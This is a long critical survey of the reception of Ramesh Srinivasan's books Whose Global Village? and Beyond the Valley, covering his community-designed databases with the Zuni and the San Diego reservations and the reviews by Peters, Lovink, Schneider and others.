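# Reception and criticism of Ramesh Srinivasan's books and public advocacy

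## What the two books argue

Ramesh Srinivasan is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies how digital technology affects people who use it but have no part in designing it. His curriculum vitae (Srinivasan, 2024) lists a degree in industrial engineering from Stanford, a master's from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a doctorate from Harvard, a post at UCLA since 2005 and the directorship of its Digital Cultures Lab since 2015. Two of his books address this subject for general readers. *Whose Global Village?* (2017) draws on more than a decade of projects with indigenous and rural communities. *Beyond the Valley* (2019) criticizes the large technology companies and explores alternatives to them. It was published during Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, which Srinivasan advised.

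### Whose Global Village?

The title of *Whose Global Village?* is a response to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who used "global village" to describe a world joined by instant electronic communication. Srinivasan opens the book with the sentence "The new technology revolution is neither global nor cross-cultural." In an interview named after the book, the media scholar Henry Jenkins (2017) asked him what earlier writers had misunderstood.

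Srinivasan's "not global" refers to access. Many people still lack a usable connection, and he argues that providing one does little about inequality, because people with money and power can already get more out of the same tools. Wider access also brings the company that supplies the tools more users and more data to sell. "Not cross-cultural" refers to how the tools are designed. Decisions about how a search ranks its results and what information a profile page collects carry the assumptions of a small number of firms to everyone who logs on.

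One such assumption is that information should circulate freely. Srinivasan told Jenkins that some of the communities he works with deliberately guard knowledge to protect their traditions. *Collaborations*, an account by the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center, the tribal museum of the Zuni people of New Mexico, gives an example of what can go wrong when information circulates freely. In 1923 a filmmaker working for the American Museum of Natural History in New York filmed Shalako, a sacred Zuni ceremony. The Zuni then banned all filming of their ceremonies, but the film entered the public domain, and digital copies are nearly impossible to recall. In 2013 the two museums agreed on a remake. The Zuni museum added narration in Zuni, corrected the captions and cut scenes that outsiders, and some Zuni, should not see.

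Srinivasan's alternative is to begin with what a community wants and then decide what to build. The book's second chapter applies this to villages in southern India. In a related 2012 article, he compared two villages in Andhra Pradesh over two years. People in Ardhavaram received video cameras and made films about their own lives, while people in Kesavaram held ordinary spoken meetings. He reported more consensus and collective action in Ardhavaram. With only one village in each group, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the cameras from other differences between the villages.

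In an interview for UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan*, a profile published with the book, Srinivasan said he wanted Facebook and Google to give users some choice over what the software shows them. He was not asking the companies to publish their code.

### Fluid ontology and the Zuni catalogue

The book's most technical idea is the fluid ontology. An ontology here is the set of categories and relations a database uses to organize its contents. A fluid ontology is one that a community creates itself and keeps revising.

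Museums show why this might matter. A cataloguer first chooses the fields of a record (object type, date of creation, dimensions) and then the approved terms that may go into them. In *Digital Museums and Diverse Cultural Knowledges*, Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues (2009) grant that such standards are useful because museums can pool their records and a visitor who has learned one system can use the next. But they object that the standards leave knowledge out. If there is no field for the prayer that goes with a pot, the prayer is not in the catalogue, and the people who know it cannot add it. Many museums had by then added blogs, podcasts and tagging, but these mostly left the catalogue record unchanged. Srinivasan and his colleagues call for people with a lasting relationship to an object to change the record itself, and they expressly reject a system in which anyone can tag anything.

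The Zuni project applied this idea. When representatives of the tribe and its museum visited the Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology at Cambridge, they found every description of a Zuni object inadequate, according to the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center. Many descriptions were wrong, and some objects had none. Srinivasan, Becvar and colleagues described two kinds of mismatch in *Diverse Knowledges and Contact Zones within the Digital Museum*. Museums and Zuni told different stories about the objects, and the museum records left out how people used them.

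The American Museum of Natural History in New York had listed one textile as a "Hopi blanket", attributing it to another Pueblo people. A visiting Zuni delegation recognised a diamond pattern in the weave and identified the textile as a Zuni ceremonial shawl. Jim Enote, who directed the Zuni museum, and other delegates estimated that about 80 percent of Zuni descriptions in most museums contain discrepancies or misinformation. They have long experience of the collections, but "discrepancies" covers much more than errors.

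The shawl also shows that two arguments are mixed together here. Any museum could correct a wrong tribal name within its existing categories. Fluid ontology is meant to solve a different problem, where a record correctly says "shawl, wool, Zuni" but has nowhere to put who wore the shawl, or when.

The database that followed is called Amidolanne, Zuni for "rainbow". It works roughly like this:

1. Museums in the United States, Britain and Japan send copies of their Zuni records and images to a database that the Zuni keep at Zuni.
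2. The museum's original description stays in the record, in the museum's words.
3. Zuni members add corrections, stories and accounts of use, as text, video or sound.
4. The Zuni decide which of these additions go back to the museum.

In *Designing Technology to Support Non-Western Community Knowledge*, Srinivasan describes the aim as sharing knowledge "as it stands". Curators, archaeologists and Zuni each keep their own voice, with no common standard to filter them.

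Building it was slow. In *Interim Performance Report*, written for the federal agency that funded the work, Srinivasan (2010) says that the makers of the catalogue software used by several partner museums had shown little interest in letting data flow out of it, so the team commissioned a separate linking system. The first prototype held only images and records from the Zuni Day School. Four Zuni curators each chose ten images and interviewed ten people, mostly older Zuni, asking them to pick three pictures and describe what they saw. The plan was for people to eventually type comments straight into the system, but this was a serious obstacle for elders who spoke English as a second language.

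According to the report, staff at the Zuni museum had also begun to treat a catalogue entry as a first step that others would add to, and they said the project was restoring some confidence in working with outsiders. A grant-holder wrote the report for a funder, so some optimism is to be expected. Still, the renewed confidence mattered, given Zuni's past experience with researchers. The media theorist Geert Lovink (2017), in *Tech Anthropology Today*, quotes a passage of the book in which Zuni partners describe earlier social scientists who came, made their customs exotic and took away whatever served their own careers.

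Describing a further lesson from the book's fourth chapter, Srinivasan told Jenkins that a good system can prompt people to meet and talk away from the screen, and need not store their knowledge. On that view, a Zuni elder's conversation with a curator over three photographs counts as a result even if no one writes it down.

### Tribal Peace

At Zuni the museums' categories stayed in place and Zuni accounts joined them. In an earlier project, Tribal Peace, the community made the categories from scratch. Srinivasan (2007), in *Ethnomethodological Architectures*, describes it as an information system for 19 Native American reservations in San Diego County, California, whose people descend from the Kumeyaay, Luiseño, Cupeño and Cahuilla nations. (Lovink's introduction to his interview calls them Navajo, which looks like a slip; the Navajo Nation is in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah.)

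The reservations are far apart, with poor roads between them. In 2001 Hewlett-Packard gave the local tribal chairmen's association $5 million over three years for computers and a wireless network, according to Ross Frank's *The Tribal Digital Village*. Tribal members built the towers and learned to maintain them. The tribes' leaders invited Srinivasan to add a place where the reservations could share and preserve their own material.

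Srinivasan spent most of the first six months attending meetings, visiting schools and getting to know people. Residents then made short videos about health practices, language, history and politics, some of them with his help. In April 2004, 45 people from 14 of the reservations met at San Pasqual to decide how to file the videos. They watched them, discussed what came up, and wrote each topic on a whiteboard once everyone agreed it was relevant. Then they grouped the topics and named the groups. They put "Ocean", "Desert" and "Darkness and Light" under "Image Themes", a heading few librarians would have chosen. Srinivasan says he only observed and a moderator only kept time. The committee agreed to meet every few months and change the scheme as new material arrived.

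"Fluid" here means that people meet and revise the structure. When Srinivasan and Jeffrey Huang introduced the term in 2005, in *Fluid Ontologies for Digital Museums*, the structure was also meant to adapt through software agents that tracked what visitors looked at. By 2007 Srinivasan said that the structure did not respond to browsing, and that this kind of fluidity prioritized in-person discussion. He also wanted to keep global standards, and favoured a hybrid in which each community runs its own scheme and a higher layer of common standards links them.

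When Srinivasan evaluated the system, about 310 people had opened accounts, which he estimated was 6 percent of the reservation population. Frank counts more than 1,500 regular users of the wider network by March 2004, so most people with a connection had not signed up. Between August and December, account holders opened more than 90 percent of the 83 categories each month. Srinivasan took this as a sign that the scheme suited its users. It may well have, but the logs include no other scheme for comparison, and people can click through a menu without finding it natural.

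He found that use rose and fell with his own presence. Average time online peaked at about three and a half hours in May 2004 and had fallen to 14 minutes by November. The variety of material people looked at changed in a different pattern, and he linked its high points to use of the system in schools. He wrote that "the jury remains out" on whether such a project could survive without its researcher. He added in a footnote that in April 2006 people were still using the system at or above the average level of the study months.

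### Beyond the Valley

*Beyond the Valley* makes the same complaint about the internet that most people use. Srinivasan argues that users enjoy instant search results and next-day deliveries, but a few wealthy technologists in Silicon Valley and China make the decisions. Their companies collect users' data and earn money from it, he says, while users have no say in what the products do next. He cites the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, as an example of what happens when profit comes before democracy.

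Srinivasan (2019) has chapters on disinformation, discriminatory software, automation, gig work, basic income and blockchain, and several on Africa and Latin America. He needs the chapters on Africa and Latin America for their examples of people running the internet another way. If the present internet were the only workable one, complaints about who controls it would be beside the point.

His best example is in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, where commercial phone companies had long declined to serve remote indigenous villages because they saw too little profit there. With help from a group called Rhizomatica, villages set up phone networks that they own and run themselves. Each community has its own cell tower, and local assemblies govern the system. Calls cost a fraction of the commercial price, and by Srinivasan's account more than sixty communities have joined. He had already described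 the work to Jenkins in 2017, stressing that a phone network suits languages that people speak but have rarely written down. The users have the powers he says Facebook's users lack, since they own the equipment, set the rules, and don't give a distant firm their data in exchange for the service.

M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, supports the narrower claim that innovation happens in Kenya, but not that users can own the technology they use. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper who acts as an agent, then sends the value by text message. The recipient collects cash from another agent, and neither person needs a bank account. The service fits local needs and owes little to Silicon Valley, but Safaricom, a large commercial phone company, launched it in 2007 and runs it.

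The book also describes worker-owned digital platforms in Detroit, where workers would set the terms of their work and keep the proceeds. These platforms apply the ownership idea from the Oaxaca example to businesses in a city that already has commercial competitors.

Srinivasan calls for "a new ethic of diversity, openness, and inclusivity" that would give people a say in decisions about design, profit and surveillance that now exclude them. His more specific proposals are decentralised systems, cooperative ownership, and regulation that puts human well-being ahead of company profits. He also explores a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, as one response to automation. Villages and workers can start on the first two proposals without permission, at least on a small scale, but regulation and a basic income need a government willing to act.

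"Openness" on that list seems to conflict with the first book, much of which defends the right of communities to keep things closed. The two positions are compatible if openness is an obligation on companies, which would have to explain what they collect and why, while a community like Zuni keeps control over what it shares.

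## Reviews of Whose Global Village?, 2017 to 2019

New York University Press published *Whose Global Village?* in February 2017. Few people reviewed it, and most of those who did liked it. Henry Jenkins, Geert Lovink and The Hindu, an Indian daily, each interviewed Srinivasan at length about the book. Reviews appeared in academic journals in 2019. Mikki Kressbach's *Ramesh Srinivasan. Whose Global Village?* (2019) is a two-page review in *Critical Inquiry*, and Tao Fu and Eric Tsetsi reviewed the book in *Information, Communication & Society* and *Mobile Media & Communication*.

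In the first months, critics objected to how Srinivasan had written the book, and none defended Silicon Valley against him. Ben Peters disliked his central term, Lovink wanted to hear from the people Srinivasan worked with, and a reader named David Wineberg thought the book was mostly about its author.

### The word "ontology"

Peters teaches at the University of Tulsa and wrote a history of the Soviet internet, according to *Ben Peters*, his contributor page on Culture Digitally, a site for scholars of digital media. He opens his *Book review*, published there in May 2017, by asking readers where they would start if they had to work out how to study information technology across the whole world. Peters says he would start with the big networks, such as telegraph lines, undersea cables and satellites, and with the states and markets that exchange information over them. He then admits that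 he would "probably make many of the mistakes" that Srinivasan corrects by starting from particular places.

Peters has small complaints about the style, which he finds readable but "sometimes zigzag", and about a "sometimes patchwork" use of philosophy and anthropology. His main objection is to the term "fluid ontology", which he also calls the book's chief theoretical contribution. Srinivasan traces "ontology" partly to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and to computer science, where a designer fixes the categories in advance. Srinivasan's method is meant to avoid this, so Peters wonders why he borrowed the word. He asks what "ontology" adds to the argument that "fluid research practices" would not.

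Whether the word "ontology" adds much depends on what a fluid ontology is. Peters takes it to be a way of doing research in which the researcher keeps returning to the community's own discussions and accepts that any insight is partial and may change. On that reading, he is right that the word adds little. But in Srinivasan's earlier papers, a fluid ontology is part of a database. The people who met at San Pasqual to build Tribal Peace drew up categories, and the software filed videos under them. A computer scientist would call that an ontology, and "fluid" describes what was unusual about it.

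Srinivasan's own use of "ontology" adds to the confusion. He spoke to Jenkins of the "voices, values, and knowledge practices, or ontologies" of ordinary users, which is closer to "world-view" than to the programmer's sense of the word. His curriculum vitae includes a 2012 article, written with L. Juliano, on how ontologies "limit the Reading of Identity", where ontologies are the problem. A 2013 article is subtitled "The Question Concerning Ontology", which seems to allude to Martin Heidegger's essay on technology.

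So the word covers a filing scheme, a culture's way of knowing and, at least for Peters, a style of fieldwork. A committee can quickly revise a filing scheme but not a world-view, and a community that controls its own categories may still find that most of what it knows does not fit into categories. Srinivasan seems to accept this when he says that a good system may simply get people talking, but using one word for both a filing scheme and a world-view obscures the difference between them.

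Peters also asks in passing, half as a joke, when "a fluid" will "freeze solid". It is a good practical question. If the Tribal Peace committee stops meeting, its last set of categories becomes as fixed as any museum's. This could easily happen, because in Srinivasan's own figures, use rose and fell with his presence.

Peters comes close to raising a related difficulty. He praises the book for showing that disagreement in a community can be more instructive than consensus. At San Pasqual, however, a topic went on the whiteboard only once everyone agreed that it was relevant, so anything people could not settle would have stayed off it. Srinivasan does not appear to have replied to the review in public.

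### The missing voices

Lovink is a sympathetic critic. In the introduction to his interview, which he posted to the mailing list nettime on 5 May 2017, he wrote that the book "adequately describes the moral and methodological crisis" in ICT for development, a field that tries to help poor regions with information and communication technology. He thinks the field's projects make global inequality worse, a harsher view than any Srinivasan expressed to Jenkins. He also admires Srinivasan's willingness to doubt his own training as an engineer.

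Lovink complains that the reader never gets to know anyone. He writes that the book gives little information about the places, has no extracts from interviews, and includes only a few local leaders, who do not address the reader directly. The result, he says, is "a vague cloud of secrecy around the research itself". He thinks Srinivasan keeps this distance out of respect, but wonders whether it might also hide opinions that were too ordinary, too radical, or not what Western readers hoped to hear.

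The claim that the book has "no interview extracts" is a little too strong. Lovink himself quotes an Egyptian activist from the book, who said that Egyptians did not need another NGO or website and wanted outsiders to listen and support them. The quotation does not name the activist and is mostly about being listened to. Lovink also quotes the book on the Zuni's anger at visiting social scientists, but that passage is Srinivasan's summary of what "our Zuni friends" told him, not a direct quotation from any of them.

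The reviewers' mistakes may be a sign of how little the places in the book stand out. Besides Lovink's slip about the Navajo, Peters put Zapatista territory in the southwestern United States, though it is in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. The Hindu's introduction mentions "Native American communities in Bolivia". This is weak evidence, since people writing quickly make slips about any book, but it is what one would expect if readers remembered Srinivasan's argument much better than where he had been.

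Lovink also asked whether fuller results existed elsewhere, or only in reports to donors. Fuller results did exist in academic journals. Srinivasan's curriculum vitae lists articles from 2009 and 2010 on museums and indigenous knowledge whose authors include Jim Enote of the Zuni museum and Robin Boast, Srinivasan's partner in the Zuni work. Authorship gives Enote more control over the account than being quoted would. Srinivasan also described this practice to Jenkins, saying he wants publications to be "shared in authorship, if of interest to my partners".

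Srinivasan does not always share authorship, however. He alone wrote the 2007 evaluation of Tribal Peace and two articles on revolutionary Egypt, from 2013 and 2014. He also wrote *Whose Global Village?* alone, and that is the version most people will read, so readers who want to hear from Enote have to look in the journals.

The complaint appears in Lovink's introduction, but Lovink did not ask Srinivasan about it, so the interview contains no reply. The closest thing is Srinivasan's answer when asked whether travel has become a luxury for researchers. He said that he goes only where a community has invited him, avoids the "study of" any community, and writes about "what we create and work on together". His aim is to collaborate "rather than fetishize from afar".

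This explains why the book has no portraits of village life, but not why the collaborators say so little. When two parties build something together and only one describes it, the other's silence is more noticeable than in an ordinary study. An elder who loved the database, or found it useless, could have said so in a paragraph without being put on display.

The rule about invitations is good but limited. It excludes the kind of visit the Zuni complained about, but someone has to give the invitation. At Tribal Peace the tribes' leaders gave it, and few residents went on to open accounts. It is also hard to see who could invite someone to an uprising, and Lovink lists Cairo in 2011 among the places Srinivasan went.

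Srinivasan could have defended himself better by pointing out that some of his partners guard their knowledge, and that an author who takes this seriously will leave things out. The lack of a description of a Zuni ceremony is then a sign that he did his job. I would not take this argument very far.

 The defence covers sacred knowledge, and it does not cover a villager's opinion of a video camera, which she could have agreed to share.

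None of the signed reviews is by a member of the communities the book describes. This gap matters because the book is about who gets to speak, and outside critics can only guess what Srinivasan's partners would have objected to.

### Old cases

Lovink asked about the age of the material. He pointed out that the research goes back to 2003 and 2004 and that one case study closed in 2005, while most of the literature dates from 2012 and 2013. The financial crisis, smartphones and apps came in between. He asked how Srinivasan had dealt with these changes, how local storytellers cope when platforms keep changing, and whether remote communities feel the same pressure to keep up.

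Srinivasan answered that few users have any power over how a technology is designed or what happens to their data. He called these issues "timeless" and said they stay the same "no matter what app, gadget or platform has captured the popular imagination". He did not address the questions about changing platforms or the pressure to keep up.

This defence works well for the book's general argument, since users had no more say over Facebook's design in 2017 than in 2005. It works less well for the projects, which also tested whether particular tools helped particular people. When Srinivasan gave out video cameras in a South Indian village, cameras were rare. Someone with a cheap smartphone can film the same scene and send it to a cousin in the city, and may see no need for a researcher's project, so the old result doesn't show what that person would choose.

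Lovink listed the projects' tools, which included the cameras, a stand-alone website for Tribal Peace and, for the Zuni, the commercial database program FileMaker Pro Advanced. He asked why the projects didn't use Facebook, YouTube or a wiki. Srinivasan replied that putting material on a commercial platform mostly builds value for the platform's owner, and that he and his partners think "agnostically and critically" about which systems to use. His objection to commercial platforms wouldn't apply to a wiki that a tribe hosts itself, and he didn't explain why he hadn't used one.

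Srinivasan gave Jenkins what looks like a stronger answer to the problem of his case studies' age, although Jenkins had asked about something else. He said he had learned to put his research deadlines aside, that he hoped the things he built with communities would "long outlive" any funded project, and that their meaning might become clear only with time. If so, a case from 2004 is more valuable in 2017 than when it was new, provided Srinivasan goes back and reports what happened, including whether the San Diego committee kept meeting and whether the villagers are still making films.

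Lovink also pressed Srinivasan on strategy. He said engineers never talk about "contact zones", the literary scholar Mary Louise Pratt's term for places where unequal cultures meet. He asked how Srinivasan would get his ideas into the technology industry, and who else was going to do it. Srinivasan spoke about bringing academic fields into dialogue and pushing the companies towards a "social contract" with the public, but did not say how to push them. *Beyond the Valley* is partly an attempt to provide ways of doing so, with its proposals for regulation and cooperative ownership.

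### A book about its author?

David Wineberg reviewed the book for LibraryThing, a website where readers catalogue and discuss books. His review carries less authority than a specialist's, but it is the most hostile of the signed responses and gives specific reasons. He found the book mostly about Srinivasan and thought it had the wrong title. He valued fluid ontology, the only new idea he found in it. He wrote that the concluding pages return to a "now ancient argument" about big companies forcing the same product on everyone. He also objected that stopping ethnographers from adding their own bias "is not what the concept of global village is about".

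Wineberg then suggests that Srinivasan might have meant that the internet could damage cultural diversity much as careless extinction damages biodiversity, and that neither should be left to the trickle-down from big business. Srinivasan made a similar argument that spring, when he told Jenkins that nearly half of the world's 7,000 languages may vanish within a century, and that systems reflecting "the voices of the few" cannot connect diverse peoples. So Wineberg had understood the argument, but he complains that the fieldwork obscured it.

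Other readers did not object to the title. Peters compares the digital global village to the Holy Roman Empire, which was famously neither holy, Roman nor an empire. Luc De Keyser (2017) builds *Sizing up the Global Village*, a column for the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, around McLuhan's phrase and ends by hoping for a worldwide network of many villages instead of one.

Peters and Jenkins agree with Wineberg that Srinivasan writes a lot about himself in the book. Peters says that Srinivasan regularly returns to his own experiences and difficulties, and considers this a strength. Jenkins calls his accounts of being distrusted "brutally honest". Anthropologists often write this way so that readers can see where the observer's assumptions might have influenced the account. Srinivasan had good reason to do the same, given how earlier researchers had treated the Zuni.

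Wineberg wanted less of the author in the book and Lovink wanted more of other people, so both were objecting to how it divides its space. Cutting the self-examination would have satisfied only Wineberg. Giving some of those pages to Enote, or to a villager from Ardhavaram, might have helped with both complaints.

### The favourable notices

De Keyser gives the fullest summary of the parts of the book that are not about databases. He reports that only 10 percent of households in Egypt had internet access, and that the protesters of 2011 relied on unions, mosques and local councils, while social media mainly let the rest of the world follow the protests. In parts of New Guinea, people who can't afford to make calls keep their phones on in case someone offers them work, and use them as torches when hunting crocodiles at night. These cases support Srinivasan's claim that people adapt technology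 to ways of life its designers never imagined.

The Zuni want their ancestral objects back, and De Keyser also writes that a digital museum "cannot even begin to fulfill the Zuni sense of ownership". This is a bigger problem for Srinivasan's project than De Keyser seems to notice. If he is right, even a perfect catalogue with every Zuni correction would leave the shawl in New York. Srinivasan's system improves what museums know about the objects they hold, but it doesn't settle whether they should hold them.

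The second half of the column covers start-ups that serve small, close groups of users. De Keyser says, as a compliment, that it is "almost as if they took cues from Srinivasan's findings", but does not claim that any of them had read him.

Dan Earle (2018) recommends the book without reservation to teachers in *Education Forum*, the magazine of an Ontario teachers' union where he works in the communications and political action department. He writes that Srinivasan "challenges everything we've come to blindly accept about technology" and that education workers should not ignore him. He reports as a finding of the fieldwork that marginalised groups could benefit from technology they create around their own needs. The projects offer some support for this, but less than he suggests. His review is good evidence that the book reached people outside universities, but it adds little to the case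 for the book's conclusions.

Jenkins is the best-known of the admirers and the closest to the author. He discloses that he knew Srinivasan as a master's student at MIT and that he wrote an endorsement for the book, calling it "a powerful corrective to various forms of cyberutopianism". His introduction to the interview is more substantial than the endorsement. He argues there that changes a Western designer sees as democratisation may break down distinctions of rank that have helped a culture survive, so an archive needs different levels of access, depending on what the community wants to protect.

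This is one of the more interesting claims about the book, but rules about who may know what can protect a community from outsiders and also keep knowledge from some of its own members. The issue comes up in practice, as when the Zuni museum chose to cut scenes that some Zuni should not see. A designer who defers to "the community" has to decide whose account of its rules to follow, and neither Jenkins nor Srinivasan goes into this in the interview.

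Jenkins also asked whether cultures can share an archive at all if they organise knowledge so differently, or whether they must compromise. Srinivasan talked about the community phone networks in Oaxaca and agreed that people sometimes need to come together over problems such as climate change, but he did not say what a compromise would look like. Ten years earlier he had given a more useful answer, proposing local schemes with a layer of common standards above them.

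### Endorsements, and After the Internet

Much of the praise for the book comes from endorsements used to sell it. Srinivasan's website prints two, from the activist group the Yes Men and the Native American campaigner Winona LaDuke, under the heading "Selected Reviews". The bookseller Book Curl prints both, along with others from Jenkins, the media scholar Lisa Parks and Cenk Uygur, who founded the online news programme The Young Turks.

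Some of the people who praised the book had ties to Srinivasan. He told Lovink in 2017 that he and Parks were together describing the Oaxaca work as "network sovereignty", and in 2021 they published an article on it with D. Aragon. His curriculum vitae says he is a frequent host or commentator on The Young Turks. Such ties are not unusual in publishing, and there is no reason to think the praise was insincere, but it can't count as independent judgement. Parks predicted that the book was "bound to stir up debate", but judging by the reviews, it caused little.

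Book Curl's list also quotes a line from The Museum of the Future, a blog by the Dutch museum consultant Jasper Visser. It says the book reinforced the writer's belief that new technology, social innovation and community-driven design belong together. Visser had already recommended Srinivasan's talks in a 2014 lecture, reprinted in *The Museum of the Future* (Visser, 2017).

Polity Press published *After the Internet*, by Srinivasan and Adam Fish of Lancaster University, in October 2017, according to Schweitzer Online. The book is about how activists, hackers and indigenous communities use parts of the existing internet for their own purposes. There seems to be no independent signed review of it. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai praised its "rare balance between alarmism and hope" in an endorsement included in the Abbey's bookshop listing.

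## Reviews of Beyond the Valley, 2019 to 2021

MIT Press published *Beyond the Valley* on 29 October 2019. The book got more publicity than *Whose Global Village?* but fewer reviews. Nathan Schneider (2019), who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote the fullest one for *Times Higher Education*, five days before the book was published. *Engineering & Technology*, the magazine of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, also ran a review that October, which Srinivasan's website links to. In January 2021 Michael McCallister posted a long and favourable review on Goodreads.

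Neither *Kirkus* nor any academic journal seems to have reviewed the book. Scholars of Mexican telecoms or Kenyan start-ups could have tested its best chapters, but they appear not to have written about it.

### Schneider's count

Schneider is sympathetic to Srinivasan. He calls the book's agenda necessary and likes its range, which covers Uganda, Kenya, southern Mexico, Catalonia and public housing in Red Hook, Brooklyn. He highlights Srinivasan's appeal to readers to "recognize ourselves, the users, as potential designers". He writes that too many consumers follow the excited reports of Apple's latest products but see nothing of the hardware hackers in Shenzhen's markets, whose devices he considers at least as inventive and far cheaper.

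Schneider discloses that Srinivasan interviewed him about cooperative start-ups for the book. Schneider had published his own book on the cooperative tradition in 2018, so he had reasons to welcome this one, and it would be hard to attribute his complaints to hostility. He was also judging the proposals as a specialist in one of them, a demanding test for a book aimed at the general public.

Schneider objects mainly to the book's timing. Critics of Silicon Valley used to have few readers, but by late 2019 the companies faced European regulators and American politicians across the political spectrum. He therefore considers another account of their faults less valuable than it would have been a few years earlier. He describes the first 16 of the 25 chapters as a largely American critique built on recent events, and finds that fewer than 100 of the more than 300 pages deal with international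 examples. He says the rest would be familiar to "a moderately woke technologist in Palo Alto".

The table of contents in Penguin Random House's catalogue mostly supports him. The titles of chapters 19 to 22 refer to Africa, Uganda, Kenya and Mexico. Chapter 18, "A President's World", is probably about Vicente Fox, the former president of Mexico, whom Srinivasan interviewed. Five chapters of average length would fill about a fifth of the book, or 60 to 70 pages. Foreign examples also appear elsewhere, so "fewer than 100" is believable.

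The first 16 chapters are not all critique, though. Chapter 12 is called "Protecting Work and Workers" and chapter 14 explores a universal basic income. Chapter 9, "Bernie is Born", may belong with them, since Srinivasan's introduction counts people who pool resources behind grassroots politicians among its hopeful examples. Adding these three to chapters 17 to 25 gives twelve chapters out of 25 on alternatives of some kind. Titles are a rough guide, but they suggest that the book divides its space fairly evenly between problems and remedies. They also suggest a very uneven split between the United States and the rest of the world.

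The second imbalance matters more because Srinivasan promises "innovators around the world" in the subtitle. China is a particular gap. He names it throughout as the other centre of power, but admits in the introduction that he does not discuss its big technology companies in detail because he could not get enough first-hand interviews. The reason is honest, but the book's account of corporate power still rests mainly on five American firms.

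### Old news and a wrong number

One Goodreads reader complained in December 2020 that two-thirds of the book covered the failings of big technology companies, which is close to Schneider's figure (16 of 25 chapters, or 64 percent). The reader thought that this part mainly cited other people's research, and that the original insights came in the last third, where Srinivasan draws on his own research.

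Srinivasan described his method in fairly similar terms. In January 2020 the editor Sophie Roell interviewed him for *The best books on Silicon Valley*, a feature on the website Five Books. He told her that the book combined his conversations with public figures, his own fieldwork, and good journalism from outlets such as the *Guardian*, the *Intercept* and ProPublica.

McCallister quotes, without comment, a finding from the book that cannot be right. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to see how many it would wrongly match with police mugshots. Srinivasan writes that the error rate was 5 percent for Congress as a whole and 39 percent for nonwhite members. Five percent of 535 members is about 27 people, but 39 percent of the roughly 100 nonwhite members then in Congress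 would be about 39 people, more than the total. The ACLU actually reported that people of colour made up 39 percent of the false matches, although they were only about a fifth of Congress. This implies an error rate of about one in ten for nonwhite members and one in 25 for white members, which is still evidence of bias but much weaker than the book's claim.

In his launch interviews, Srinivasan came close to accepting the criticism that the book's material was familiar. In *Professor discusses his new book which explores modern internet use* (2019), an interview with Jessica Li of UCLA's student newspaper, the *Daily Bruin*, he said that his themes appear "every single day in the mainstream media" and gave this as a reason for writing. He wanted a style closer to journalism than to scholarship. He told UCLA's education school magazine that the book was for a general public, and he told Roell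 that he had aimed for a broad book, with a few chapters each for people interested in gig work, African technology, and other subjects.

This is a fair but incomplete answer to Schneider. Someone who has never thought about how Facebook makes money needs the first 16 chapters, even if a critic who writes about technology for a living does not. Will Leben, another Goodreads reader, found the many first-hand examples and interviews compelling. But the needs of newcomers justify including the American material better than they justify its length. Newcomers were the least likely to have heard of a village phone network in Oaxaca, and they had to read most of the book to reach it.

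### Are the proposals thin?

More harshly, Schneider argues that the book leaves to others the "theoretical acuity, narrative depth and sophisticated proposals" that would loosen Silicon Valley's hold on people's imaginations. He does not describe a sophisticated proposal or name one that Srinivasan missed, so the charge is hard to test.

The book proposes several remedies. Besides cooperatives and a basic income, Srinivasan's introduction lists privacy-protecting systems, portable benefits (which workers keep when they change jobs), union organising and worker councils. He also wants engineers to learn to consider the social effects of what they build. McCallister gives a similar list from the later chapters, including community networks in Detroit and Catalonia, a university project on artificial intelligence in Uganda, and BRCK, a Kenyan start-up that makes cheap boxes for connecting to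 the internet. McCallister calls these practical examples of possible remedies and adds that Srinivasan offers no panaceas.

McCallister and Schneider can both be right, because an example and a proposal serve different purposes. The Oaxaca network proves that villages can run a phone system. A proposal would have to explain who should pay for the next hundred networks, what licence they would need, and what happens when a large company decides it wants the customers after all. Srinivasan does raise the last issue, and the reader who complained about the two-thirds also credits him with asking whether the Oaxaca network's success could undermine it by attracting commercial firms. He examines the problem more closely than Schneider's summary suggests, but he doesn't offer an answer.

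Rowena, a designer who reviewed the book on Goodreads in November 2020, found the "call to action abstract" and the copyediting poor. She wanted to read about successful and failed attempts to involve users in design, and about how the habits of technology companies' product teams help or hinder inclusion. Her request is more useful than Schneider's because she specifies the missing evidence. Srinivasan's 2007 evaluation of Tribal Peace, which reported falling hours of use, is the kind of evidence she wanted.

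### Srinivasan's answer

Srinivasan does not seem to have replied to Schneider by name. His website links to the review without comment. The closest he came to a reply was in the interview with Roell, three months after the review, when he said that many books "start and end with critique" of Silicon Valley and that his was meant to propose a comprehensive set of actions, which he then described in three groups.

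1. Governments should investigate monopolies. Amazon, for instance, sells cloud computing to other businesses and also runs a shop. If what it learns from the first gives it an unfair advantage in the second, he would count that as monopolistic.
2. People whom a technology affects should help to design it. Where software that predicts crime turns out to be racist, he sees only two acceptable courses: to ban or suspend it, or to redesign it with the communities it harms and give them power over how it is built and audited.
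3. Workers who lose their jobs to automation or gig work should get money and retraining for secure, unionised jobs.

The rule about policing software is the most concrete of these proposals, since a city council could adopt it. The council would still have to decide who speaks for a neighbourhood whose residents disagree, a problem Srinivasan also left open in his first book. He told Roell that state attorneys general had already begun the kind of investigations his monopoly proposal calls for. He acknowledged doubts about economic proposals, saying of a universal basic income that the question is "at what cost?" and asking how anyone could put a price on a person's data, an obstacle to schemes that would pay users for it.

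Roell then asked whether the big companies were too rich for anyone else to compete with, and Srinivasan agreed. He said that Global Voices, an international network of bloggers whose work he admires, had no chance against Facebook without help, so governments should regulate the market and subsidise non-profit alternatives, or perhaps Facebook should pay for them. He ended, "We have to figure out ways to do this." The book places its hopes in small alternatives, so this is its central practical problem, and his answer supports Schneider's complaint more than anything in the review itself does.

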